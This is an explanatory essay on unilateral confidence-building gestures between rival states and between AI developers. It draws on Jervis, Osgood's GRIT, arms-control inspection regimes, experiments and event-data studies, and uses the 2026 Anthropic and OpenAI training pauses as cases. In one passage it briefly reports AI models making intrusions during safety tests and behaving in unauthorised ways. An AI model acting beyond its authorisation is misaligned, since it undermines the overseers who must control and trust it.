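# Unilateral confidence-building gestures between rival states and AI developers, and their effect without verification

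## What unilateral gestures are and how to tell whether they work

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of building a model. Amodei wanted the extra weeks to tighten security and improve alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human values). Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees away from work on raw capability.

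A unilateral confidence-building gesture is a conciliatory step that one side in a rivalry takes without first getting anything in return. It may be a leader's visit to the other capital, a declaration renouncing a weapon, or an act of public restraint like Anthropic's delay. The side making the gesture hopes its rival will feel safer and hold back too. But most gestures come without verification, that is, agreed ways for others to check that a promise is kept, such as inspections or data exchanges. The rival may believe the promise, ignore it, or use the other side's restraint to get ahead.

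Anthropic's delay is not a clear-cut example of a gesture, because Amodei presented it as safety work and made no offer to anyone. Neither is a slowdown at its competitor OpenAI three months earlier. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It gave two reasons: a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, and early signs that a coming model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added that the whole field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. Both companies slowed down for their own reasons, but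 their steps count as gestures because they acted alone and in public while urging restraint on everyone else. States also have mixed motives, and a government that suspends an expensive weapons programme may do so partly to save money.

### The security dilemma

Gestures make sense only if rivals compete because of the security dilemma: much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe, so they arm as well, and everyone ends up worse off. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), gave the standard account.

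His example is the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that large threatened a country with colonies and overseas trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German navy was a weapon against Britain, but thought the British tended to forget that they could seize Germany's colonies and trade in any quarrel.

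Jervis modeled the choice as a game in which each side either cooperates (C) by holding back or defects (D) by arming. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side ranks the outcomes DC > CC > DD > CD, with its own move written first. Arming alone is best, then mutual restraint, then an arms race, and holding back while the other side arms is worst. In the Stag Hunt, based on Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, each side prefers mutual restraint to arming alone, so the ranking is CC > DC > DD > CD. CD is the worst outcome in both games, and a side that makes a unilateral gesture voluntarily moves to CD in the hope that its rival will also cooperate, bringing them to CC.

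How rash a unilateral gesture is depends on how much a side would lose if it cooperated and the other defected (CD). Jervis held that fear of this outcome drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. If the loss is bearable, a side no longer has to choose without knowing the other's move, because it can wait to see that move and then respond.

AI developers have little room to wait. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Militaries that adopt AI face similar pressure. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warns that fear of being second could lead militaries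 to cut testing short, creating a "race to the bottom" on safety even without an arms race in the usual sense.

Rival states sometimes overlook the option of mutual restraint. In a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, W. G. Nicholson weighed what would follow if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if both did, and he favoured building. Jervis noticed that Nicholson never considered what would happen if neither country built one. The most modest purpose of a unilateral gesture is to get that option considered.

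A reassuring gesture helps only if the rival is seeking security. Models of signalling separate security-seeking states, which would keep to mutual restraint if they trusted it, from aggressive ones, which would exploit the other side's restraint. Leaders have misjudged rivals in both directions. When the US Senate examined the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that felt threatened by it should recall the proverb about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection proved Soviet guilt, and reassurance would have been wasted. British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite mistake and treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis concluded that their policy was well designed for a Germany content with the status quo, but that it helped destroy Europe.

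### Visits, declarations and restraint

A leader who visits a rival state suffers politically mostly at home, where the trip angers allies and opponents who see it as a surrender. The visit can't be undone, but it doesn't bind either side to anything or change how many weapons each has.

Declarations are easier to make. A government can promise in a speech never to use a weapon first, and the next government can withdraw that promise in another speech or quietly make plans that ignore it. Any penalty comes later, if someone catches the government breaking its word. Theorists call a statement "cheap talk" when an honest and a dishonest sender would find it equally easy to make.

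Restraint imposes losses for as long as it lasts. OpenAI wrote of "great cost" and delays to its research. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, noted that Amodei also wrote of costly delays, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut left it with Wall Street's expectations to manage. Because of such losses, some scholars think a costly signal can partly substitute for verification. A moratorium, or declared halt, is easy to reverse because whoever declared it can lift it at will, though the lost weeks cannot be recovered. Destroying weapons is much harder to undo.

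Restraint can also be partial. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledged would win back some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He also said the company would extend the delay if its security was not good enough by January. A competitor judging what Anthropic has given up therefore has to guess what research continues and when the big run will start. It has only Amodei's word on both, so to the competitor the restraint is no more than a declaration.

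### What inspection adds

Unilateral gestures are a type of confidence-building measure, which is any step, taken by one side or by agreement, that aims to reduce a rival's uncertainty about intentions or activities. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) wrote that AI laboratories, not only states, could carry out many such measures themselves. They saw it as an advantage that the measures are often voluntary and easy to modify or discard, because parties unwilling to sign a treaty may still take part. But because a rival can so easily change or drop these measures, they are weak evidence of what it will do next year.

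Two European agreements show the difference that verification makes. In 1975 thirty-five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, adopted the *Helsinki Final Act* at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). They undertook, on "a voluntary basis", to give 21 days' notice of military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, since an exercise of that size can look like preparation for an attack. Each state decided whether to invite foreign observers, how many could come and what they could do. Each also decided whether to give notice of major troop movements outside manoeuvres. The signatories also promised to promote visits by military delegations. Over the next decade compliance ranged from "spotty to non-existent", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Europe Security Pact Approved*.

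In September 1986 the same conference produced the *Document of the Stockholm Conference*, which took effect at the start of 1987. The states lowered the threshold for notice to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and doubled the warning time to 42 days. Observers gained the right to attend exercises of 17,000 troops or more. States also agreed not to hold exercises of more than 75,000 troops unless they had announced them more than a year ahead.

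The larger change was that any participant that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection. The other state had to reply within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36 hours of the request. A dispute over whether the reasons were good enough could not delay the inspection. A team of up to four then had 48 hours to inspect from the ground, the air or both, and its government sent the findings to every participant. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, and sensitive installations stayed closed to inspectors.

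The Los Angeles Times reported that Moscow had never before given foreigners an automatic right to inspect conventional forces deep in its territory. Lars Erik Lundin, looking back on the conference, recalled that the military establishments of several countries had also resisted strongly. Joseph Schärli, who took part in the negotiations, reviewed the reports of 18 inspections and found that states had generally wanted to apply the rules as agreed, though there were rumours that some inspections had followed the letter of the rules more than the spirit.

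Under the Helsinki rules, a neighbour who received no notice could not tell whether there was no exercise or an exercise nobody had announced. After Stockholm, the neighbour could find out by inspection in two days, and a refusal would itself have been grounds for suspicion. But inspection shows only what the other side is doing now. Jervis argued that even a perfect inspection system could not guarantee against aggressive intentions later, but that it would give warning and so make it safer to cooperate in the meantime. He added that breaking one large bargain into many small ones also makes cooperation safer, since each side can see how the last exchange went and loses little if the other cheats. The same idea underlies GRIT, the psychologist Charles Osgood's 1962 strategy of announced unilateral steps.

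### Watching without permission

An unverified promise may still be observable, although people often use "unverified" to mean that nobody can see whether the promise holds. Rivals can learn a good deal from satellites, seismometers and spies without the other side's cooperation. The Stockholm negotiators distinguished this kind of observation from inspection. One paragraph of their document recognises that "national technical means", a state's own monitoring equipment, can play a role, and the paragraphs after it set out the right of inspection. In practice, a state whose intelligence services detected an unannounced concentration of troops could use that as its ground for demanding an inspection.

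A rival state can partly check a halt to underground nuclear tests without inspectors, because seismometers in other countries detect large explosions. It can tell far less about whether a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first will hold, because the pledge involves nothing a satellite could photograph. This difference exists even when both gestures are made without any verification.

AI training seems closer to the second. A competitor can see a model come out, but can detect that a training run has not started only months later, when no release arrives, and a missing release has several possible explanations. Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026) relayed this complaint about OpenAI's August pause in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Commenters called the company's safety checks close to a black box, and one wondered whether laboratories would learn to announce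 a safety pause whenever a run had gone badly, since outsiders can hardly tell the two apart. Competitors presumably know more than commenters do, from customers, suppliers and the engineers they hire away from each other, though it is hard to say how much more.

### Belief, reciprocation and the pace of the competition

A gesture can succeed in three senses: it may change what the rival believes about the side that made it, it may lead the rival to reciprocate with restraint of its own, or it may slow the competition as a whole. Success in one sense does not guarantee success in the others, and much of the disagreement about gestures arises because people have different senses in mind.

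Praise is the response most easily mistaken for reciprocation. Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay on September 12, 2026, and both Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceX voiced support. Later that month, Anthropic itself was weighing the launch of a new model to counter the success of OpenAI's latest, according to The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*. When Amodei announced the training delay in November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours with a proposal for flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people, but UA.News described no matching pause.

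A rival may also believe a gesture but not answer it. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, described a "deep" version of the dilemma in which both sides would give up expansion if they could be secure, but shifts in power, new technology or events outside their control prevent that. Better information about each other's motives would not make them secure. Conversely, a rival sometimes distrusts a gesture entirely but matches it because its own public expects an answer. Even real reciprocation between two rivals may barely change the overall pace if a third keeps going. If OpenAI had matched Anthropic week for week, the Chinese developers six to twelve months behind would have been closer.

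Even when a rival does hold back, the evidence that the gesture was the cause is nearly always poor. Leaders tend to make gestures when relations are already improving, because a gesture then looks safe and a friendly reply likely. The improving relations may explain both the gesture and the reply. Or the rival may have planned to hold back anyway, for financial or technical reasons, and been happy to let the other side take it as a courtesy.

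The two AI slowdowns of 2026 show why timing alone is weak evidence of reciprocation. OpenAI paused in August and Anthropic delayed in November, but Amodei attributed the delay to Anthropic's own standards and denied that any incident had prompted it. Shared alarm could also have produced both slowdowns, even if neither company was responding to the other. Liu recounted that Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its models during safety tests in July, the month of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, and that Britain's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised behaviour by both companies' models in early August.

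Behaviour alone seldom reveals a rival's motives. Jervis pointed out that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, and that a fearful state will suspect a friendly gesture is meant to lull it. Western leaders took the North Korean attack of 1950 as proof that Stalin would run high risks to expand, but documents that surfaced decades later indicate that he approved it only because he was convinced the United States would not resist. Historians of the Cold War can at least consult archives and occasional private remarks, such as the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov's warning to an American reporter in 1946 that Western concessions would bring only further demands. For AI companies in 2026, the available evidence is public statements and some leaks. Judging a policy also requires asking both whether a friendlier one would have done better and, as Jervis notes, whether a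 tougher one might have achieved more.

Famous cases are weak evidence of how often rivals respond to gestures. Textbooks include celebrated journeys and the conciliation of Hitler, but they mostly leave out offers that a rival received politely and did nothing about. Those offers may well be the most common kind.

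## The view that one side can start a thaw alone

Charles Osgood, who devised GRIT, thought a thaw could start the way an arms race does, without an agreement. After 1945 the United States built nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union built them in reply, though no treaty required either to do so. In October 1961 Osgood told Tocsin, a disarmament group at Harvard, that the speed with which each side copied the other's hostile moves was a hopeful sign, because governments that responded so quickly might also respond to friendly moves. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (The Harvard Crimson, 1961) reports a small example he gave. Early that year Moscow returned the airmen of an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane, President Kennedy repeated that U-2 spy flights were over, and editorials in both countries began to portray the other side quite differently.

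### Why Osgood expected an answer

Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, described how deliberate escalation works. One side acts without asking the other, which pushes the opponent to respond, more aggressively if possible. The acts grow gradually because technology, logistics and the level of fear limit how fast anyone can go. Osgood proposed keeping this pattern but making each act lower tension. One side takes small conciliatory steps that don't endanger it, the other reciprocates some of them, and both can then risk larger ones. He called this approach graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT).

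Osgood expected the rival to respond to a gesture because of how he thought people reason about enemies. They find consistent judgements easier to hold than mixed ones, which he called "psycho-logic". People who see their own side as kind and fair assume the other side must be cruel and unfair. They accept their own side sending troops to a friendly country on the enemy's border, but are outraged when the enemy does the same. In the 1960s many Americans could not believe that the Soviet Union and China had fallen out, because they thought two bad countries ought to be friends, and they suspected a Communist trick. Osgood argued that stress makes this worse, because past a certain level of anxiety people fall back on their strongest habits and see fewer alternatives, just when they most need new ideas.

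Osgood thought a rival would be too frightened to consider calmly what kind of state would make such a gesture, as rivals do in the signalling models. It would take a single gesture for a trick, and any speech explaining the gesture for part of the trick. He told the Harvard group that words will be misunderstood until deeds clarify them. In his view, only a long run of acts that do not fit the enemy image can wear it down, and the acts must also reduce the anxiety that keeps the image in place. He added that an opponent's own voluntary reply does more to make it conciliatory than anything the initiator does, which is why he cared so much about getting a reply of almost any kind.

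### The rules

Osgood set out rules for the strategy in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, and the later version has ten. Sarah Bidgood, who proposed in 2020 that Washington and Moscow try GRIT again, notes that the later list puts much more weight on protecting the initiator if the other side defects. No step may reduce the initiator's ability to inflict unacceptable nuclear retaliation or cripple its ability to meet a conventional attack in kind. Osgood regarded the nuclear deterrent as a base from which a country could take limited risks. In Jervis's terms, he was making sure that a country that cooperated alone would never suffer too much harm.

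Within that limit the steps start small. If the opponent replies with something genuine and of reasonable size, the next step can be larger. If not, the steps continue at about the same level of risk. They should also vary in kind and place. A country that cut only its submarines would end up weak in submarines, and an opponent under steady pressure in one field has few ways to reply. If a cultural step is followed by one in trade and then a military one, the opponent can answer whichever it finds easiest. Osgood would begin in the calmest regions. His suggestions in 1961 included leaving some foreign bases and making the American early-warning system work in both directions, to show that Washington did not mean to strike first.

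The initiator announces each step some time ahead and describes it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. This gives the opponent a friendly way to interpret the step and avoids alarming it with a sudden move. A large step without warning might look like a loss of nerve and encourage aggression. Under the 1962 rules, which the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reproduces, the opponent should also be unable to predict the field, place or time of a step before it is announced. Each announcement invites a response without specifying one, because an exact demand carries an implied threat. Osgood thought that mixing threats with promises would destroy the credibility of both. A government would need to control its conciliatory steps as closely as it would control a war.

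The initiator then does what it announced, on schedule, whether or not the opponent has promised anything. It keeps taking steps for a considerable time even if the opponent doesn't respond. Osgood compared this to pounding steadily on a nail and knew it would anger most military men. Elected leaders might not like it either, since they can lose support at home if the opponent doesn't reciprocate.

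The last rule, that initiatives must be as unambiguous and as open to verification as possible, bears most directly on gestures without verification. Osgood argued that rivals could begin without first agreeing on inspection, but he never held that gestures work when nobody can check them. He thought intense suspicion made rivals so secretive, and that early, low-risk, obviously honest steps would gradually reduce both the suspicion and the resistance to inspectors. By this test, a promise never to use a weapon first is a poor opening step, as is an AI company's decision not to start a training run. A halt to nuclear explosions in the atmosphere is a good one, and Osgood cited Kennedy's 1963 exchange with Khrushchev, which began with such a halt, as the only real trial of his strategy.

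The rules do not specify when the initiator should give up. If the opponent never replies, the initiator keeps taking small steps, which add up until the first two rules stop them. If the opponent does reply, the steps grow, and so does the gain from cheating. Bidgood cites a similar objection by the scholar Nicholas Wheeler that nothing in GRIT guarantees a rival who was trustworthy on small matters will stay so when the stakes rise. Osgood defended GRIT by arguing that doing nothing when tension is high is also dangerous, and that with GRIT the risk "comes in small packages". This is a fair answer about the early steps but a weaker one about the later steps, which are no longer small.

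### Etzioni's gradualism

Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist at Columbia University, was arguing at the same time for a similar policy, which he called gradualism. It also began with limited gestures that required nothing in return, and he called the strategy one of "maximum gain, minimum regret". But he expected less of the gestures. They would open communication and build some trust, and arms control would then freeze the growth of arsenals as a step toward abolishing them. Osgood also hoped that initiatives would give negotiations momentum, so the two differed partly in emphasis. Osgood wrote that GRIT was more like courtship than marriage, with each side watching the other and sometimes leading, sometimes following.

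Etzioni also doubted that a thaw would last unless someone dealt with the underlying disagreements. In a 1962 talk, covered in The Harvard Crimson's *'Gradualist' Stresses Synchronized Peace*, he called for "synchronized treatment" of the cold war, the arms race and the conflicts between the blocs. Osgood focused on reducing fear, but Etzioni thought the two sides also had real disputes. If Etzioni was right, a gesture could completely calm a rival without ending the competition.

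Another sociologist, Irving Louis Horowitz, liked the idea but doubted its assumptions. In *Unilateral Initiatives*, he distinguished it from unilateral disarmament, in which one side dismantles its forces quickly and completely whatever the other does. He thought advocates of unilateral initiatives took for granted that American and Soviet society were growing more alike, when peaceful coexistence could just as easily intensify their rivalry. He also doubted that workers in arms factories would welcome a policy that threatened their jobs. Contrary to Osgood, he suspected that unilateral steps become practical only once negotiation has already eased the tension, in which case they may be more a result of a thaw than a cause of it.

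### Testing the rules on students

Experiments can avoid that problem, because the experimenter decides who makes a gesture and when. Psychologists mostly used the Prisoner's Dilemma, played for many rounds. *Influence Strategies*, by Pruitt, Crocker and Hanes, gives an example in which a player earns 6 points if both cooperate, 3 if neither does, and 10 for defecting against a cooperator, but loses 4 for cooperating against a defector. To test a strategy, the experimenter has a student play against an opponent that follows a script, then counts how often the student cooperates.

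Svenn Lindskold of Ohio University ran several tests of GRIT itself. In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) had 32 individuals and 32 groups play 30 rounds each against one of four programmed opponents. The GRIT opponent made a general statement of intent, announced its choices and retaliated somewhat when the subject exploited it. Another opponent made announcements to deceive the subject. A third silently played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the subject's last move. The control cooperated half the time.

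GRIT drew more cooperation than any of the other three opponents, from groups as well as individuals. But in the last ten rounds all four opponents cooperated every time without announcing it, and by the end subjects who had spent the previous twenty rounds with a liar were cooperating about as much as those who had played GRIT. The samples were small, averaging sixteen players or groups per opponent. GRIT was also the only opponent that made truthful announcements, so the students may have been responding to its conciliation or just to knowing what it would do next.

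A real initiator usually moves first and gives its rival the chance to take advantage, so Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, varied the order of play. Ninety-six subjects faced a simulated player that cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and every time in the last ten. In the middle ten, it either kept cooperating half the time, as a control, or used GRIT, announcing and following a conciliatory strategy with some retaliation. Some subjects chose before the simulated player, some at the same moment and some afterwards. GRIT produced more cooperation than the control in all three orders, even when subjects chose second and could most easily exploit the other player. The difference also lasted through the final rounds, unlike in the earlier experiment. The reason is unclear, so the safer conclusion is that GRIT helps to get cooperation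 started.

Lindskold also reviewed the experiments on Osgood's proposal in a 1978 *Psychological Bulletin* article. Pruitt and colleagues surveyed a wider literature in the later 1980s. They found that people reciprocate an initiative more readily when the initiator explains it as an attempt at mutual cooperation and when the two expect to deal with each other again. People also reciprocate more when the initiator is the stronger party, perhaps because they are less likely to mistake its generosity for weakness. This supports Osgood's insistence on keeping the means of retaliation. But Pruitt and colleagues called the research evidence "not substantial" for other parts of the strategy, including keeping up a series of steps without a reply, varying the steps and inviting an answer to each one. Those parts are much of what makes GRIT different from ordinary friendliness.

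Patience is the most doubtful part. Tit-for-tat also opens with a friendly move, but it stops cooperating as soon as the other side takes advantage. *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010) describes a 1971 experiment in which Wilson expected a more forgiving opponent to do better. Pairs of male students played against scripted opponents that they thought were similar pairs. Two of these opponents followed tit-for-tat but never defected more than two or three times in a row, to keep mutual punishment from continuing indefinitely. Both drew less cooperation than plain tit-for-tat, and less than a harsher opponent that punished every defection twice.

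Wilson's forgiving opponents explained nothing, so he tested patience without the announcements that Osgood thought gave it meaning. Some evidence also supports patience at the start. Komorita and Mechling, cited by Pruitt and colleagues, found that tit-for-tat worked better after a period of unconditional cooperation, and better still after longer periods of up to ten rounds. Santa Barbara (1972) examined games between real players and found that the pairs who reached a high level of cooperation combined cooperative signals with firmness. These findings favour generosity with a limit. Osgood's rules limit the size of each step but set no definite limit on how long to continue.

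How well patience works depends on the opponent. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a computer tournament of Prisoner's Dilemma strategies in 1980, tit-for-tat won. A more patient version, which retaliated only after two defections in a row, would have beaten it if anyone had entered it. In a second tournament, with 63 entries, the patient version came 24th because more of the other programs exploited it. Kuhlman and Marshello found that even strict reciprocity failed to produce cooperation from human players who mainly wanted to do better than their opponent. Those players are the closest laboratory equivalent of the aggressive type of state, and none of these results suggests that a gesture would make such a state cooperative.

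Marc Pilisuk's work simulated a real arms race more closely. He had already tested Osgood's proposal with Paul Skolnick in 1968, and had helped to develop a game with 21 levels of cooperation instead of a simple choice between cooperating and defecting. Pilisuk (1984), in *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, let players ask to inspect each other's weapons before the move that counted, refuse inspection, or launch a surprise attack. Scripted opponents moved real players markedly towards disarmament, whether they matched the player's moves or followed a conciliatory script. But when two real players faced each other, they tended to use the inspections to deceive, and some attacked first out of fear even when the attack had virtually no chance of succeeding.

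### How far a student resembles a government

The main objection to applying these results to governments is that students in such games risk only a few points and see the other side's move at once. In Lindskold's experiments, a subject could tell almost immediately whether an announcement was true, but a government that hears a rival promise to cut missile production may wait years to find out, or never find out.

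In computer simulations where players sometimes make the wrong move or misread the other's, tit-for-tat can trap two willing cooperators in a cycle of punishment that neither meant to start. Crescenzi and colleagues report that Wu and Axelrod ran such games with a 1 percent error rate and got good results from a version of tit-for-tat that sometimes lets a defection pass. This supports Osgood's case, since governments often misread each other. But the errors in these games are random. A rival may instead hide its defections on purpose, and forgiving those defections would encourage it to hide more of them.

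The small stakes in these experiments are a harder problem. Lindskold showed that people will often decline to exploit a partner who has left itself open, but the subjects gave up only a handful of points by doing so. The partner's moves were also scripted, so the experimenter could keep them generous indefinitely without having to consider allies, a budget or an election. Those pressures are the main reason Osgood's advice to continue without a reply is hard to follow.

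The experiments were also arguably unfair to Osgood. He was trying to calm frightened people who had hated each other for years, and students playing a thirty-round game bring little fear or hatred for a conciliatory opponent to reduce. The experiments therefore test his rules better than his psychological theory. GRIT could work better between real enemies than between strangers, because there is more fear to remove, or it could work much worse, because enemies will not believe the conciliatory gestures.

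### Reciprocity in the record of daily events

Political scientists have also looked for reciprocity outside the laboratory, in how states have treated each other. They start from news reports of one state's acts towards another, such as a protest, a trade deal or a troop movement. Coders score each act on a scale from conflict to cooperation and add up the scores by week, month or year. Researchers then use a statistical model to estimate how much a state's behaviour depends on its own past behaviour, which they call inertia, and how much it depends on how the other state has just treated it.

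The best-known study, Goldstein and Freeman's *Three-Way Street* (1990), analysed relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989. It tested whether states behave in a way that would reward the combination of cooperative initiatives and reciprocity that Osgood and the game theorists had recommended. On the whole, it found that they do. According to Crescenzi and colleagues' summary, all three countries showed inertia and tended to answer cooperation with cooperation, and none became more cooperative after hostile treatment. Relations improved despite repeated partial setbacks. Goldstein and Freeman's conclusion that there would be no return to major hostility has held up poorly.

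Some of the details are less encouraging for an initiator. The United States reciprocated more than the Soviet Union over the whole period, but less consistently over time. Its tendency to return accommodating Soviet moves fell sharply in the 1980s, the decade of Gorbachev's initiatives. Third parties also mattered, since hostility between Moscow and Beijing rose as Washington's relations with both improved. The responses were also small. In the model in Goldstein's *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (1995), which is built on the same findings, states return less than they receive and mostly continue their previous behavior. Goldstein calculated that partial reciprocity can still sustain cooperation almost as well as full reciprocity if both sides care enough about the future.

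Rajmaira and Ward examined the same three countries, also in 1990, but found no evidence of short-term reciprocity. Each state's behaviour towards its rival followed mainly from its own past behaviour towards that rival. A crisis or a kind gesture could push relations between the superpowers away from their normal level for a while, but they then drifted back. The normal level changed slowly over the years.

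If Goldstein and Freeman are right, a friendly month brings a slightly friendlier reply that the initiator can build on, whereas if Rajmaira and Ward are right, relations soon return to their normal level. The second result is less of a problem for Osgood than for someone who believes in a single dramatic gesture, because he never expected one step to do much. A long enough series of steps might shift the normal level, but neither study shows how long that would take, and it may take longer than most governments stay in office.

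Other studies have mixed findings. Crescenzi and colleagues report Lebovic's 2003 finding that both superpowers were more willing to tolerate hostile acts after a period of cooperation, which fits Osgood's idea that friendly exchanges build tolerance. Leng found that states in military crises reciprocate coercion more strongly than cooperation. Goldstein and Pevehouse (1997) found that in the Bosnian war of 1992 to 1995, Serb forces behaved more cooperatively towards Bosnia after NATO had punished them, the opposite of what a believer in conciliation would predict. In *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001) found plenty of reciprocity among 12 pairs of states and other parties, but not enough to raise cooperation over the long run.

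The largest test, *Detecting reciprocity at a global scale* (Frank, Obradovich and colleagues, 2018), applied a new method to a much bigger record of events and found reciprocity between many pairs of countries. Those pairs cooperated more steadily, punished lapses more often and forgave single lapses sooner. In the remaining pairs, countries were more likely to exploit each other's cooperation. This is good evidence that reciprocity is common, but it is less helpful to a government considering a gesture towards a particular rival, because the government must know before acting which kind of pair it belongs to. The countries that reciprocate may also be mostly ones that already get along.

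Event data can show whether friendly acts by one state tend to precede friendly acts by its rival. On balance they seem to, though weakly and perhaps only over years. The data are much worse at showing whether the rival held back. A warm speech counts as cooperation, so a government that praises a gesture and goes on arming can appear to have reciprocated. A decision not to build a missile makes no news and usually gets no score, and the same is true of a secret programme.

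As in single cases, timing does not establish cause in these records. Most of the thousands of events they contain are routine diplomacy, and only a tiny share are announced, unilateral concessions of the kind Osgood had in mind. The average response to all friendly acts may therefore be a poor guide to how a rival responds to such a concession.

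## The view that restraint without verification proves little

A government that plans to arm has as much reason to promise restraint as one that means it. Even in the Stag Hunt, the friendlier of the two games Jervis described, a side that intends to arm does better if its rival holds back (DC) than if the rival also arms (DD), so it gains by announcing peaceful plans. Such an announcement is cheap talk, and sceptics conclude that a rival should learn nothing from it.

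Cheap talk works well enough between people who want the same thing. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can use a wave to settle who pulls over, since neither gains by misleading the other. Rivals share an interest in avoiding a ruinous race, but each also gains when the other holds back. Each therefore has a reason to promise restraint even if it plans to race, so the promise alone is weak evidence of what it will do.

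### What a gesture is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, makes the argument exact. In its odds form, applied to a gesture, it reads:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance that a security-seeking rival makes the gesture ÷ chance that an aggressive rival makes it)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival is security-seeking. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. If both types of rival would make the gesture 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 leaves them unchanged, so the observer's estimate stays at 30% after the gesture.

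The result depends on how often an aggressive rival would show the same restraint, which is easy to forget. People ask whether a peaceful rival would act this way, find that it would, and feel reassured. If an aggressive rival would do the same 60% of the time, the observer's estimate that the rival is peaceful rises from 30% to 39%. If it would do so 30% of the time, the estimate rises to 56%.

A gesture can even reduce trust. Peaceful governments may hesitate to make one for fear of looking weak, while aggressive ones are eager to seem harmless. If peaceful governments would make the gesture 60% of the time and aggressive ones 90%, an observer who sees it should lower the estimated chance that the rival is peaceful from 30% to 22%. If those rates are reversed, an observer who sees no gesture should lower the estimate from 30% to about 10%, which gives a dishonest government one more reason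 to make the gesture.

All these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how often aggressive governments make conciliatory gestures. The sceptics assume that aggressive governments make them nearly as often as peaceful ones do. That is plausible for a speech but less so for a step that requires real sacrifice, though how well sacrifice separates honest gestures from dishonest ones is also disputed.

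### The incentive to lull

Besides improving its reputation, an aggressive rival may use a gesture to persuade the other side to relax, then get ahead while the other side stands still. In September 1938 Hitler said that the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, was his last territorial demand in Europe. German troops entered Prague the following March.

Whether a rival benefits from lulling the other side with a false promise depends on how much it could gain and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose it gains 10 by secretly breaking its promise but loses 5 if it is discovered in time. It then loses on average once the chance of discovery exceeds two-thirds. If the gain is 100 because the winner of a short sprint can dictate terms afterwards, and the loss is still 5, that threshold rises to about 95%.

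With most weapons, a state gains little by hiding a few. A superpower that concealed fifty extra missiles in the 1980s would have changed almost nothing, since each side already had thousands of warheads. A hidden lead in AI might matter more. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the doubling time for the length of tasks that models can reliably complete at roughly four months. At that rate, a developer that trained in secret for six months would have models that could handle tasks nearly three times as long. Still, American companies have held leads of six to twelve months over Chinese ones without settling the competition. The argument depends on AI speeding up its own development enough to make a short lead permanent.

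In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled how much time a paused leader would have to react. In the model, the follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which initially account for 81% of its progress. As the gap closes, there are fewer ideas to pick up, so the follower needs 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that has stopped. A short pause is therefore less risky for the leader than the six-month gap suggests.

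A long pause is harder to sustain, even if both sides have agreed to it. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months whether or not anyone is training, so a follower that broke the agreement after two years would need only 5.7 months to catch up. Cooperation stops being worth the cost of monitoring at about month 19, when the time left to respond falls below 6.9 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months even at the start of the pause, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan offers these figures as a scenario, not an estimate. They also assume that the parties pay for monitoring, which a unilateral gesture doesn't include. A dishonest developer could also pause, accumulate chips and use them to train faster later, so it would lose less by pausing than it seems to.

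### Why observers discount sincere gestures

Bayes' rule describes an observer who weighs each gesture fairly, but political scientist Ole Holsti (1962) argued in *The belief system and national images* that leaders act on their image of a situation rather than on the situation itself. He studied John Foster Dulles, US Secretary of State from 1953 to 1959.

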